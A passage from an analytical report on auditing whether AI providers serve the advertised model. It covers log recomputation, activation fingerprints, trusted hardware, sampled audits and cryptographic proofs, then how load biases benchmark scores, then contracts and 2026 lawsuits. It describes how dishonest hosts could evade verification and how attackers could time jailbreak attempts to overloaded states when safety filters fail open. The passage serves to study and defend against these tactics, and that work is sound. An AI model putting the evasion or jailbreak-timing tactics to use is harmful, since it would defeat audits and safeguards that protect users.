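The auditor also has to decide which setups count as honest. For the same model, switching from vLLM to another common software library caused deviations about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main baseline, but a provider that used it might reasonably object to that choice.

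The auditor doesn't need a seed at temperature zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three deviated more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could evade this kind of check by serving the advertised model only at temperature zero.

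Providers often use speculative decoding, which Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested. They outline a way to check it, but the provider would have to log how it accepted or replaced each token.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

If the provider also saves a summary of the model's activations, the auditor needs far fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values from the final layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the saved summary.

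In Ong and colleagues' tests of TOPLOC, honest runs differed in the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values, even across different GPUs. With a hidden instruction added to the prompt, at least 67 values differed, even when the instruction only told the model to praise tacos. But TOPLOC only narrowly separated 8-bit from 16-bit models. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, needed 2 tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 16 to detect an 8-bit cache.

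These fingerprints have been useful in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used strangers' computers to generate text and TOPLOC to check their work. Checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Because the contributors didn't know which outputs the project would check, they had a reason to be honest about all of them. *VeriLLM* (2025) likewise hides from each machine whether a request is real or a check.

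A fingerprint proves that the right model read the text, but a different model may have written it. A provider could have a small model write the answer and the large model read it once to produce valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR can detect this because the small model's tokens would often differ from those the large model would have picked with the same seed.

The result of recomputation also depends on whose copy of the prompt the auditor uses. Suppose a customer sends 40,000 tokens of conversation, and the gateway drops the first 30,000. If the auditor reruns the 10,000 tokens in the provider's log, the results will match, but rerunning the customer's full copy should produce a mismatch, as happened when Ong and colleagues changed the prompt. The auditor also needs any hidden system prompt, which the provider has to disclose because the customer has no copy.

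### Trusted hardware

Most developers of closed models won't give an auditor the weights. One alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The chip hashes the software and weights loaded into it and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. If the hash matches one that an auditor has approved, the customer knows which software and weights the machine loaded.

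*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. That is acceptable for some uses but a lot for a provider already short of capacity. Song objects that the customer still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has served Claude on both, so attestation on Nvidia hardware would have covered only part of its service.

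An attested program can also contain the rule an auditor is looking for. MorphServe, the research system that moves layers to 4 bits under load, could have the same hash under heavy and light load because the switching is part of the program. The auditor would have to read the code to find it. Attestation would also have missed the memory bugs at Z.ai, since the servers were running the software the company had installed. Checking weights has the same limit, since Patodiya's broken files matched their recipe exactly and still didn't work.

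Attestation doesn't cover what happens outside the protected area, either. If a gateway shortens the conversation before it reaches the chip, the attestation is still valid. To close this gap, the customer could encrypt the request so that only the attested program can open it, or the provider could put the gateway inside the protected area.

### Auditing a closed model at random

Guo and colleagues reduce the overhead of verification by checking only a few requests. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. For every request, it then saves about 1 kilobyte of data per token about the model's choices and sends the customer a commitment to that data. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and only then demands a check. A trusted program reruns the request at full precision and reports how far the served model's probabilities were from the reference,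 without revealing the weights.

Saving the data lowered throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The check took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference, but the provider would have to run it only a few thousand times a day. The prototype runs the check inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so it avoids special GPUs but still relies on a chip maker, even though Guo and colleagues present the framework as independent of trusted hardware.

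A single check detected a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, but detected 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues argue that these rates are enough because repeated audits raise the chance of detection, as repeated sampling does for the rare signs that IRIS detects.

If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each check of a bad answer has a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The scheme assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests, but a state that appears only under heavy load may affect far fewer. If the provider uses 8-bit arithmetic on 1% of requests, the same chance of catching it would take about 23,000 audits at the lowest measured detection rate. Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at no more than 1 in 100,000 per request. At that limit, 23,000 audits would have a 21% chance of wrongly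 flagging an honest provider at least once, so the auditor would have to wait for several flags, which would take even more audits.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, then produces a proof that the committed model generated a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights.

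Making the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, after 986 seconds of preparation. They repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. A system that proved the finished answer in one pass, as in recomputation, might need far less time.

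FlashProve, which Song considers the most efficient earlier system, took 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as prefill took on an eight-GPU server. Like zkLLM, it proves the computation of a version of the model that uses integers instead of the floating-point numbers real services use. The two versions can choose different tokens on long texts, and when they do, even an honest provider can't produce a valid proof.

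Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, works with ordinary floating-point inference. The provider records the calculation while answering, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within rounding error. In tests on honest runs, none of the roughly 3.8 million pieces checked failed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time and occupied 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 10 milliseconds. Tests on larger models covered only parts of the process or far fewer samples, so the computing time and storage needed for a leading commercial model are still unknown. Song has not yet finished proving that this faster version keeps the weights secret.

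By default, the system is only guaranteed to catch a provider if at least half of the computation, or half of the chosen tokens, is wrong. The provider could retry in secret until the random sample missed the bad pieces, so Song assumes up to 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which requires 105 samples from each of three groups. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples per group and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

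In one test, quantizing all of the model's main matrix calculations made 68% of the pieces fail, above the default limit. A system that quantized only a few layers during a surge might stay below that limit. Song also found that an ideal cheat could skip 19% to 55% of the computation, depending on what the proof recorded, by ignoring the least important parts of a text 16,000 to 32,000 tokens long.

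FlashProve-Next's commitment also covers hidden prompts, effort settings and the rules for turning a request into the model's input. A provider that secretly changed any of these couldn't produce a valid proof. But if the committed rules allowed the provider to shorten long conversations, the proof would still pass, and the customer might never see the rule.

### One bad answer, four possible causes

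Suppose a customer ends a long conversation with a hard question and gets a poor 300-token answer. The provider might have used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, sent the request to the wrong group of servers, lowered the reasoning effort, or dropped the first half of the conversation. Each check would catch some of these:

| Check | 4-bit weights | Wrong server group | Lower effort | Dropped history |
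|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite or continuous tests | If scores fall enough | If enough test requests go astray | On hard problems | Only with long conversations |
| Honest, complete log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation from the provider's log | Yes | If the results differ beyond noise | No, if the log has the lower setting | No, if the log has the short version |
| Recomputation from the customer's copy | Yes | If the results differ beyond noise | If the effort setting is part of the prompt | Yes |
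| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the approved program fixes the precision | If the software or weights differ | Only if the approved program fixes the effort | Not if the gateway is outside |
| Song's proofs | Yes, if most layers are affected | If the results differ beyond noise | Yes | Yes, unless the committed rules allow it |

If the provider controls effort with a hard limit on reasoning tokens instead of an instruction in the prompt, recomputation can miss it, because the model would have chosen every token up to the cut-off anyway. The auditor should then look at the point where the reasoning stops. If the model would almost certainly have continued, something other than the model's own choice ended the reasoning.

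An honest log catches all four with almost no overhead. The more demanding checks are worth doing mainly because they don't depend on the provider's honesty. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to log everything, commit to each entry as it sends the answer, and let an auditor with access to the weights recompute a random sample. The auditor should take extra samples from times when the log shows the longest queues. If the servers switched to 4-bit weights at those times, recomputing a few answers of ordinary length would probably reveal it.

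Verification would still miss some changes, such as the Claude Code bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from idle sessions. A check on Anthropic's API would have confirmed that the right model had correctly processed what it received. To find the bug, an auditor would have had to compare the whole conversation on the user's screen with the text that reached the model.

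## What an evaluation result still supports

An evaluation score estimates how often a model in a certain configuration succeeds at a certain kind of task. If some users get a different configuration, the score still holds for the one the evaluator tested, but it may be too high or too low for those users.

### What the number refers to

"The model scores 80%" is shorthand for "the model gets 80% of this benchmark's questions right on average with the weights, settings, prompts and software used in the test." Readers tend to extend that claim to questions the benchmark doesn't contain and to configurations nobody tested.

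Official work on benchmark statistics has dealt mainly with the test questions. In guidance introduced by *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that benchmark reports can mix up different notions of performance. As ExecutiveGov reports, accuracy on a benchmark's own questions can differ from "generalized" accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions it represents. NIST estimated generalized accuracy for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. But it reached the models through APIs, so even a perfect estimate would describe only what those APIs were serving during the tests.

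### Calculating the error

Suppose a service has several serving states, such as full quality, reduced reasoning effort and a weaker fallback model. Let *w* be the share of requests that a state handles and *P* the model's accuracy in that state. The average accuracy that users get is:

$$P_{\text{served}}=\sum_s w_s P_s$$

The shares add up to 1, so the error of the evaluated score is:

$$P_{\text{eval}}-P_{\text{served}}=\sum_s w_s\,(P_{\text{eval}}-P_s)=\sum_s w_s L_s$$

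*L* is each state's loss compared with the evaluated configuration. Each state adds its share times its loss, so a state identical to the evaluated configuration adds nothing.

In the following invented case, the evaluator tested the model at full quality. The two weaker states occur only at peak hours, when a quarter of all requests arrive.

| State | Accuracy | Loss | Share of all requests | Adds to error | Share at peak hours | Adds to error |
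|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality | 80% | 0 | 90% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Reduced effort | 70% | 10 points | 8% | 0.8 | 32% | 3.2 |
| Weaker model | 55% | 25 points | 2% | 0.5 | 8% | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 100% | 1.3 | 100% | 5.2 |

The published 80% is 1.3 points too high for the average request, a difference few people would notice. Someone who works only at peak hours gets 74.8%, while someone who works only at night gets the full 80%.

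The loss also depends on the task. If the reduced-effort state cut reasoning from 8,000 tokens to 2,000, that alone would lower peak-hour scores by about 10 points on competition mathematics but not at all on school mathematics, according to Ozbas and Bastopcu's curves. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the loss measured on one benchmark applies to another.

A static difference is the simplest case of the formula, in which one state handles every request. If a host sells a quantized version that scores two points lower, the error is two points for every user.

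Risvik and colleagues report that Bing has about two traffic surges a week across all data centres, and that relevance falls by less than 0.5 points during them. The longest surge in January 2026 lasted about three hours. Two surges of that length would take up 3.6% of the week, and would account for 10% of searches if traffic during them was three times the level in the rest of the week. Average relevance over the week would then fall by less than 0.05 points. This rough estimate leaves out the period of daily capacity shortages and the larger drop in fresh content.

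### More questions from the same quiet hour

Statistical error bars don't include this kind of error. If the evaluator in the example tests only at 3 a.m., more questions give a more precise estimate of the 3 a.m. score:

| Questions asked at 3 a.m. | Typical 95% confidence interval | Contains the 78.7% that users get on average? | Contains the 74.8% at peak hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | Yes | No |
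| 10,000 | 79.2% to 80.8% | No | No |
| 100,000 | 79.8% to 80.2% | No | No |

With 1,000 questions, the interval contains the average user's accuracy only because it is wide. The larger tests cost more, and their narrower intervals exclude that accuracy.

Spreading the questions over many sessions fixes this, provided the sessions follow the traffic, with more of them in hours that have more requests. If *m* sessions share *N* questions equally, the standard error is roughly:

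$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{session}}}{m}+\frac{P(1-P)}{N}}$$

The first term is the variance between sessions, and only more sessions can reduce it. If each session in the example falls entirely in one state, the session scores have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 10,000 questions over 50 sessions, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The usual formula, which ignores sessions, would give 0.4 points.

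Random variation between runs is a separate problem, and a large one for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging repeated runs at 3 a.m. reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct for the difference in load between 3 a.m. and noon.

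### Which way the error runs

In the example, the score flatters the service. Whether that is dangerous depends on what people use the score for.

| Use of the result | If the test ran at full quality and users sometimes get less |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | Either way, depending on which model loses more |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Usually errs on the safe side |
| Measuring refusals and safeguards | Either way |
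| Claiming reliability in medicine or law | Errs on the unsafe side |
| Research that uses the model to measure something else | Either way, and can create a false trend |

A ranking still holds under load if every model's score drops by about the same amount. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 79%, but at peak hours A loses 5.2 points and B only one. Peak-hour users then get 74.8% from A and 78% from B, so the published order is wrong for them. Larger gaps are less likely to reverse. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* recommends scepticism about leads of under 3 points on agent benchmarks until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

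### Dangerous capabilities and the best configuration

A test for dangerous capabilities measures what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Such a person can try again when load is low, choose the highest effort or switch to a better host, so the relevant measure is performance in the best serving state rather than the average across states. If the evaluator tested that state, the result is no less cautious when users get a weaker model under heavy load.

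A degraded configuration can be more dangerous than the best one, because harm depends on whether the model complies as well as on what it can do. Suppose the full-quality configuration can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 95% of requests for them, so it helps with 3%. If a degraded version can do only 50% of the tasks but refuses 90% of the requests, it helps with 5%. A weaker model can also cause accidents by being wrong.

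The evaluator also has to test the model in its best configuration, which is not easy through a public endpoint. Fable 5's score on one coding benchmark nearly tripled between low and maximum effort, so a test for dangerous capabilities at low effort could badly underestimate a model. Timeouts, a fallback model or a busy server during the test would also make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

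*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers part of this under capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what the model can do. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, refers evaluators to the UK AI Security Institute's methods and tells them to choose prompts and settings using different questions from those used for the final score. Because the serving state also changes over time, an evaluator who tries one prompt on Monday and another on Tuesday may pick the one that happened to run under a better serving state. Alternating the prompts within each session avoids this.

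### Refusals and safeguards

Evaluating a stronger configuration does not give the same assurance about refusals, because a cheaper version of a model may refuse more harmful requests, fewer, or about as many, as the quantization experiments showed.

The average can also hide a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Suppose the model complies with 1% of jailbreak attempts at full quality and 5% in a degraded state that handles 2% of requests. The average is 1.08%, close to the evaluated 1%. But an attacker may be able to tell from slow responses when the service is busy. Fifty independent attempts in the degraded state have a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% at full quality. The international network advises evaluators to use worst-case statistics to assess risk and averages to describe typical performance. A worst case measured during a single quiet hour may miss the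 worst serving state.

### When the safety filter is overloaded

Many services also check prompts and answers with a separate classifier, a smaller model that looks for harmful content. The classifier needs computing power too, so the operator has to decide what happens when it can't keep up. A system that lets unchecked requests through "fails open", while one that blocks them "fails closed".

If Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI models on Azure is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The customer gets a normal success code, and the only sign that the filtering failed is an error message inside the filtering results.

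Google's Model Armor, a screening service for Gemini models, behaves similarly. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists the cases in which the platform skips screening, including when it temporarily loses contact with Model Armor and when Model Armor has an internal error. In blocking mode, the platform still reports quota and permission problems as errors, so a customer who exceeds a quota would find out.

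Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether the coding agent may act without asking the user, takes the opposite approach. If the classifier's model is overloaded, the agent doesn't get automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. Searches, file reading and edits in the user's working folder continue because they don't go through the classifier. Overload therefore makes the agent less useful but not less safe. An evaluator who ran a benchmark in auto mode at a busy hour might record a lower success rate and find the agent unusually cautious.

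A small share of unscreened requests can matter a great deal when a filter fails open. If the filter misses a share *f* of harmful requests while it is running, and a share *u* of requests go unscreened, the total that gets through is:

$$f(1-u)+u$$

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and is unavailable for 0.5% of requests, about 1.5% of harmful requests get past it, 50% more than a test at a quiet hour would find. If the filter misses only 0.1%, the same outage raises the total to 0.6%, six times the tested figure. The model itself may still refuse many of these requests, which would reduce the harm.

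Microsoft and Google document what these systems do when screening fails, but not how often it fails or how much of that is due to load, although overload is likely to make filters time out. An evaluator can count the unscreened responses on Azure by checking every response for the error message. Ordinary safety tests that record only the model's text would miss the error message.

### Medicine, law and other work that needs reliability

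Someone who relies on a model for medical or legal work needs to know how it performs on an ordinary working day. A score from the best configuration overstates this performance, especially since these people often use the model at peak hours, when clinics and law firms are open. In the worked example, the relevant figure for them is closer to 74.8% than to 78.7%.

The problem is worse for rare, serious errors. Suppose a model overlooks an important clause in 1 contract out of 1,000 at full quality, but a weaker fallback overlooks one in 50. If a company has 100,000 contracts reviewed, 2% of them by the fallback, the full-quality model makes 98 serious errors and the fallback makes 40, or 29% of the total. An evaluator who estimated the error rate from the main model alone would predict 100 errors instead of 138.

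An average also doesn't show whether errors occur at random or all in one afternoon. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, presents findings on the reliability of AI agents. Tests before release can't measure the serving states of the coming year, so claims of reliability also need measurements from the live service. After three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

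### Models as research instruments

Many researchers use a model as an instrument for measuring something else. Venugopal and colleagues cite work in which a language model extracted more than 300,000 records of material properties from scientific abstracts. A changing error is worse for such work than a constant one, which is often tolerable because it affects every record equally.

Suppose 30% of newspaper articles are hostile to some policy in both 2025 and 2026. A researcher has a model label the 2025 articles in January, when it recognizes 90% of the hostile ones, and the 2026 articles in December, when reduced effort has lowered that rate to 80%. If there are no false positives, the researcher finds that 27% of articles were hostile in 2025 and 24% in 2026, and wrongly reports that opinion changed.

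The researcher couldn't detect this problem from a capability score, even an accurate one. Labelling the articles from both years together in random order would remedy it by spreading any change in the model over both groups. If the work has to continue for years, the researcher can include the same few hundred hand-labelled articles in every batch and check whether the model still labels them the same way. Running an open model with a fixed configuration would remove most of the problem.

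### When load lowers the benchmark score

Load can also make the evaluated score too low. The loss in the formula is then negative, because users get better results than the evaluator did.

Load affects scores most clearly through time limits. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents tasks to complete in a command line, each with a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that running out of time caused more than half of the failures at the default limits, and up to about 68% for some harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs an agent and gives it tools. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses with GPT-5.4 and shrank a 30-point gap to 5 with GPT-5.4 mini, so most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

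Buchanan and colleagues' results suggest how load could matter, though they didn't measure it. An agent that makes 100 calls of 15 seconds each needs 25 minutes. If a busy service takes 20 seconds per call, the same work takes 33 minutes and exceeds a 30-minute limit, even though every answer is as good as before. Claude Code retries a failed request up to ten times, waiting longer each time, and those waits would also count against the limit.

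Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates on agent benchmarks rose and fell with the time of day, probably because response times varied with traffic and incidents. They called the observation anecdotal and didn't measure the effect. The observation doesn't contradict the company's statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, since slower responses alone could explain the changes. Anthropic also pointed out that a developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do. A developer's published score could therefore be higher than the score from an outside replication, even if neither party did anything wrong.

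The machines that run the agent's programs can also distort the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model under six sets of resource limits. Under the strictest limits, the score was 6 points lower than with no limits, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5%. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level removed most of the infrastructure failures but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent could use programs that need a lot of memory, which let it solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

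How evaluators should count crashes depends on what caused them. Suppose an agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, fails 342 and loses 58 to crashes. Counting the crashes as failures gives 60.0%, and leaving them out gives 63.7%. If the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway, the lower figure is nearly right. If the crashes came from an outage unrelated to the tasks, the higher figure is the better estimate. An evaluator who doesn't know the cause can say only that the true score lies between 60.0%, if the agent would have failed every crashed task, and 65.8%, if it would have solved them all.

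The pattern of errors can help show whether failed samples have biased a result. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), about 6% of samples failed. More than 95% of the error messages pointed to outside infrastructure, and the failures came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers concluded that most runs had failed before the model wrote anything, so the losses probably didn't favour one kind of behaviour. They would have been more concerned if long outputs had failed more often, because length might be connected with the behaviour they were measuring. Overload can cause that pattern, since long answers are the most likely to miss a deadline.

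*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a comparison of three OpenAI models, offers a good procedure for short questions. The researchers kept a steady 36 requests running at a time and repeated any that met a temporary error until they got an answer. They reported the rate of temporary errors separately, but counted refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable formats as failures, because a customer would experience them that way. However, they tested the models one after another over two weeks, so any change in the service between phases would look like a difference between models. Mixing requests to all three models in random order would have prevented this.

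### Serving effects and other sources of error

Other problems with evaluations can shift scores by far more than the 1.3 points in the worked example. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another agent benchmark between two ways of calling its model. Benchmark tasks can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and fixing them raised some scores by more than 10 points.

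On a developer's own endpoint, load probably affects a model's average score much less than the choice of scaffold does. Nobody has shown a loss from load there that comes close to the effect of a scaffold. The case for this is much weaker for open models on other companies' servers, where Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results.

The evaluator also chooses the scaffold, can hold it constant and can name it in the report. Repairs to a benchmark apply to every model, so they tend to preserve the ranking. When Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after the repairs, none moved by more than three places. A serving state, by contrast, can change without the evaluator's knowledge, affect one model but not another, and affect the same group of users every day. It makes sense to put most of the effort into scaffolds and faulty questions, but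 to record the serving conditions too, because that takes very little work.

### What a report should record

Official guidance already covers much of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the agency's January 2026 draft on running and reporting benchmarks as voluntary guidance for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The international network notes that hosts may offer the same model with "materially different capabilities". It asks evaluators to keep full logs and to document the host, any known serving details, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on.

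The network lists quantization, software bugs, wrong prompt templates and changes by the provider as reasons a model may be "served in a degraded state". It doesn't list load. A report that allowed for load would need several more items:

| What to record | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| Date, hour and time zone of every request, and the endpoint's region | Compare the run with busy periods, known faults and new releases |
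| Host, service tier, model name requested and model name returned | Notice fallbacks and resellers |
| Precision, context limit and hardware, where known | Look for static differences |
| Reasoning effort, token limits, system prompt and sampling settings | Repeat the test |
| Safeguards on or off, and the number of unscreened responses | Judge what a safety score measured |
| Requests sent at once, time limits, and the delay of a fixed timing request | Estimate the load roughly |
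| Errors, retries, timeouts and cut-off answers, and how each counted | Recalculate the score under another rule |
| Score for each session as well as overall | See whether results changed over time |

The network suggests checking for degraded models by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. It recommends using the exploratory set, typically two to five questions, for this. With five questions and a true score of 80%, chance typically moves the result by about 18 points, so the check would catch a broken model but not a moderately degraded one. A few hundred questions would be more useful.

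How to handle a mismatch with the developer's score depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring dangerous capabilities should look for a host that reproduces that score. If the goal is to learn what customers get, the evaluator should keep the lower-scoring host and report it, because switching would remove the difference the test was meant to measure.

Evaluators with little money may not manage all of this, and the network doesn't say what they should put first. Times, returned model names and error counts seem the best place to start, since software can log them automatically and nobody can reconstruct them later. The number of sessions comes next, because a single session can't show change over time.

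A result could then read like this (with invented numbers): "Between November 9 and 20, 2026, the public endpoint answered 78.9% of 4,800 questions correctly at high effort, in 24 sessions spread over the day in proportion to traffic. Session scores ranged from 71% to 84%. Forty requests got no answer after three retries and count as wrong." A reader who works at peak hours could look up the sessions from those hours, and an evaluator repeating the test a year later would know which conditions to match.

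## Who answers for the difference: audits, rules and contracts

Only the company that runs a model can see most of what an evaluator would want to know about serving conditions. Contracts, consumer law and AI regulation determine whether the company must disclose this information, and whether anyone can hold the company responsible when users get something worse than the evaluated configuration. So far, these rules cover outages, advertising and catastrophic risk much better than ordinary changes in quality.

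### From the developer to the user

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's app about a drug interaction and gets a wrong answer because the model reasoned too briefly. One company trained the model, a cloud host ran it, a gateway routed the request to that host, and a software firm built the app.

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | What it loses if answers get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
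| Developer | How the model should behave | The weights and the advice it gives to hosts | Reputation |
| Cloud host | Precision, software, hardware and load | All of these, and often the effort | Customers who notice and can leave |
| Gateway or reseller | Which host it chose and which settings it passed on | The host, the settings and sometimes the prompt | Little, if customers blame the model |
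| Application builder | Delays, errors, the model name returned and its own test results | The provider, the model version and the app's prompts | Customers, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| User | The answer | At most a menu setting | Whatever the wrong answer costs |

The doctor and the patient bear most of the harm from a change that the host knows most about. Economists who study liability often recommend placing responsibility on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. When load degrades a model, that party is the host, because only the company running the servers sees the load and decides what to cut. Anthropic and OpenAI often fill several of these roles. When someone uses Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription, Anthropic is the developer, host and application builder, so it can't pass the responsibility to anyone else.

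Responsibility is harder to assign when a fault occurs between companies. In Epoch AI's tests, for example, the reasoning setting got lost between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock. Either company could have found this by sending requests through the whole chain and comparing the results. A sensible rule would require any company that changes or drops a setting to tell the next company in the chain.

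The application builder also has duties. It can pin a dated version of the model and regularly test it at the hours its customers use it and through the same route. The doctor can only check the answer against another source.

### Promises about uptime and quality

A service-level agreement is the part of a contract that sets measurable targets and the compensation for missing them. In cloud contracts, the usual target is uptime, the share of time or of requests without a server error. A 99.9% uptime target allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If a service gives weaker answers for 100 minutes a week, or about seven hours a month, its uptime is still 100% as long as every request gets an answer.

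An overloaded provider therefore has a financial reason to prefer graceful degradation to load shedding. It may owe compensation for refused requests, unless the contract excludes rate-limit errors, but it owes nothing for weaker answers. A latency guarantee creates the same incentive, since a system like MorphServe would help the provider meet it by giving up some quality.

Providers make some commitments about which model will answer, such as Anthropic's rule against substituting another model on its API when the requested one is overloaded. But a contract that names an exact version still lets the provider change the numerical precision or the hardware, unless the contract covers those too.

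Guaranteeing quality is harder, because the two sides have to agree on a test and allow for chance. A large customer could ask for a clause under which it sends 1,000 agreed questions through the public endpoint each month, in at least 20 sessions, and accuracy must be no more than three points below the score at signing. If the model normally gets 80% right and the original score also came from 1,000 questions, an unchanged service would fail by chance in about one month in twenty. The contract could therefore require a second failure before the provider owes anything. Individual subscribers can't negotiate such terms, so they have to rely on laws on advertising and consumer protection.

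### The 2026 lawsuits

In three proposed class actions filed in 2026 in the federal court for northern California, plaintiffs allege that AI subscriptions gave customers less than they had paid for.

Karl Kahn's complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), is about how much usage subscribers get. Anthropic sold its Claude Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) explains that subscribers get that much more in each five-hour session, but that their weekly limits are not five or twenty times higher. Kahn and a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, calculated that for one model the plans gave 3.5 and 6 times as much usage per week as Pro. Anthropic argued that the plaintiffs had ignored what its promises actually stated, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

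On November 6, Tse ruled that the advertising was "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case continue. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, lists negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract among the surviving claims. At this early stage, the court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Anthropic may still win.

Several parts of the ruling matter for changes in quality:

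- Anthropic had disclosed that the multiples applied per session, but two links away from its main sales pages, and Tse did not accept that this settled the matter. A provider that mentions reduced precision only in a technical blog post could face the same objection.
- Tse rejected the claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. A change in the middle of a subscription may therefore not be enough for a case, unless it breaks a promise.
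- One of the California consumer laws protects people who buy for personal use, and Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under it because Kahn had not given enough detail to show this. Many of the people who notice a weaker coding model use it for work, so they may have to rely on their contracts.

The second case is more directly about degraded answers. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Isabelo Pascual sued Anthropic for continuing to charge full fees in spring 2026, when Claude Code had become worse. The complaint also cites a change on March 26 that made session limits run out faster during weekday peak hours.

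That change was tied to busy hours, but it limited how much people could use Claude and did not affect the quality of the answers. The changes that made Claude Code's answers worse did not depend on load, but one of them, the idle-session bug, began on the same day as the usage limits and probably also used up allowances faster. A subscriber who ran out early on a weekday afternoon could have been affected by both, and separating their effects would require Anthropic's logs.

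The third case is about routing. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) describes a complaint that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, sent users' queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. The plaintiffs also allege that the company sharply cut access to its research tool, and Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* adds that the cuts allegedly came partway through fixed subscription terms. Neither report gives evidence that load triggered the alleged rerouting.

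Proof is likely to be the main difficulty in any case about quality. Kahn and Smith could calculate their multiples from usage limits, but someone who claims that a model reasoned less at noon would need thousands of graded answers or the provider's records, which a court can order it to hand over. Pascual's complaint relies on problems that Anthropic itself had acknowledged, so a company that describes its faults frankly in public may be easier to sue than one that stays silent. Lawmakers could reduce this disincentive by lowering penalties for providers that disclose a fault promptly.

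The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services gives consumers more specific protection. A company that changes a subscription service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract must have a valid reason that the contract provides for, and must inform the customer clearly. If the change harms the customer's use more than slightly, the customer can normally cancel. Lowering the default effort for a month could meet that threshold. It is less clear whether ten minutes of degraded service would, since the provider could call the harm minor.

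### What the AI laws require

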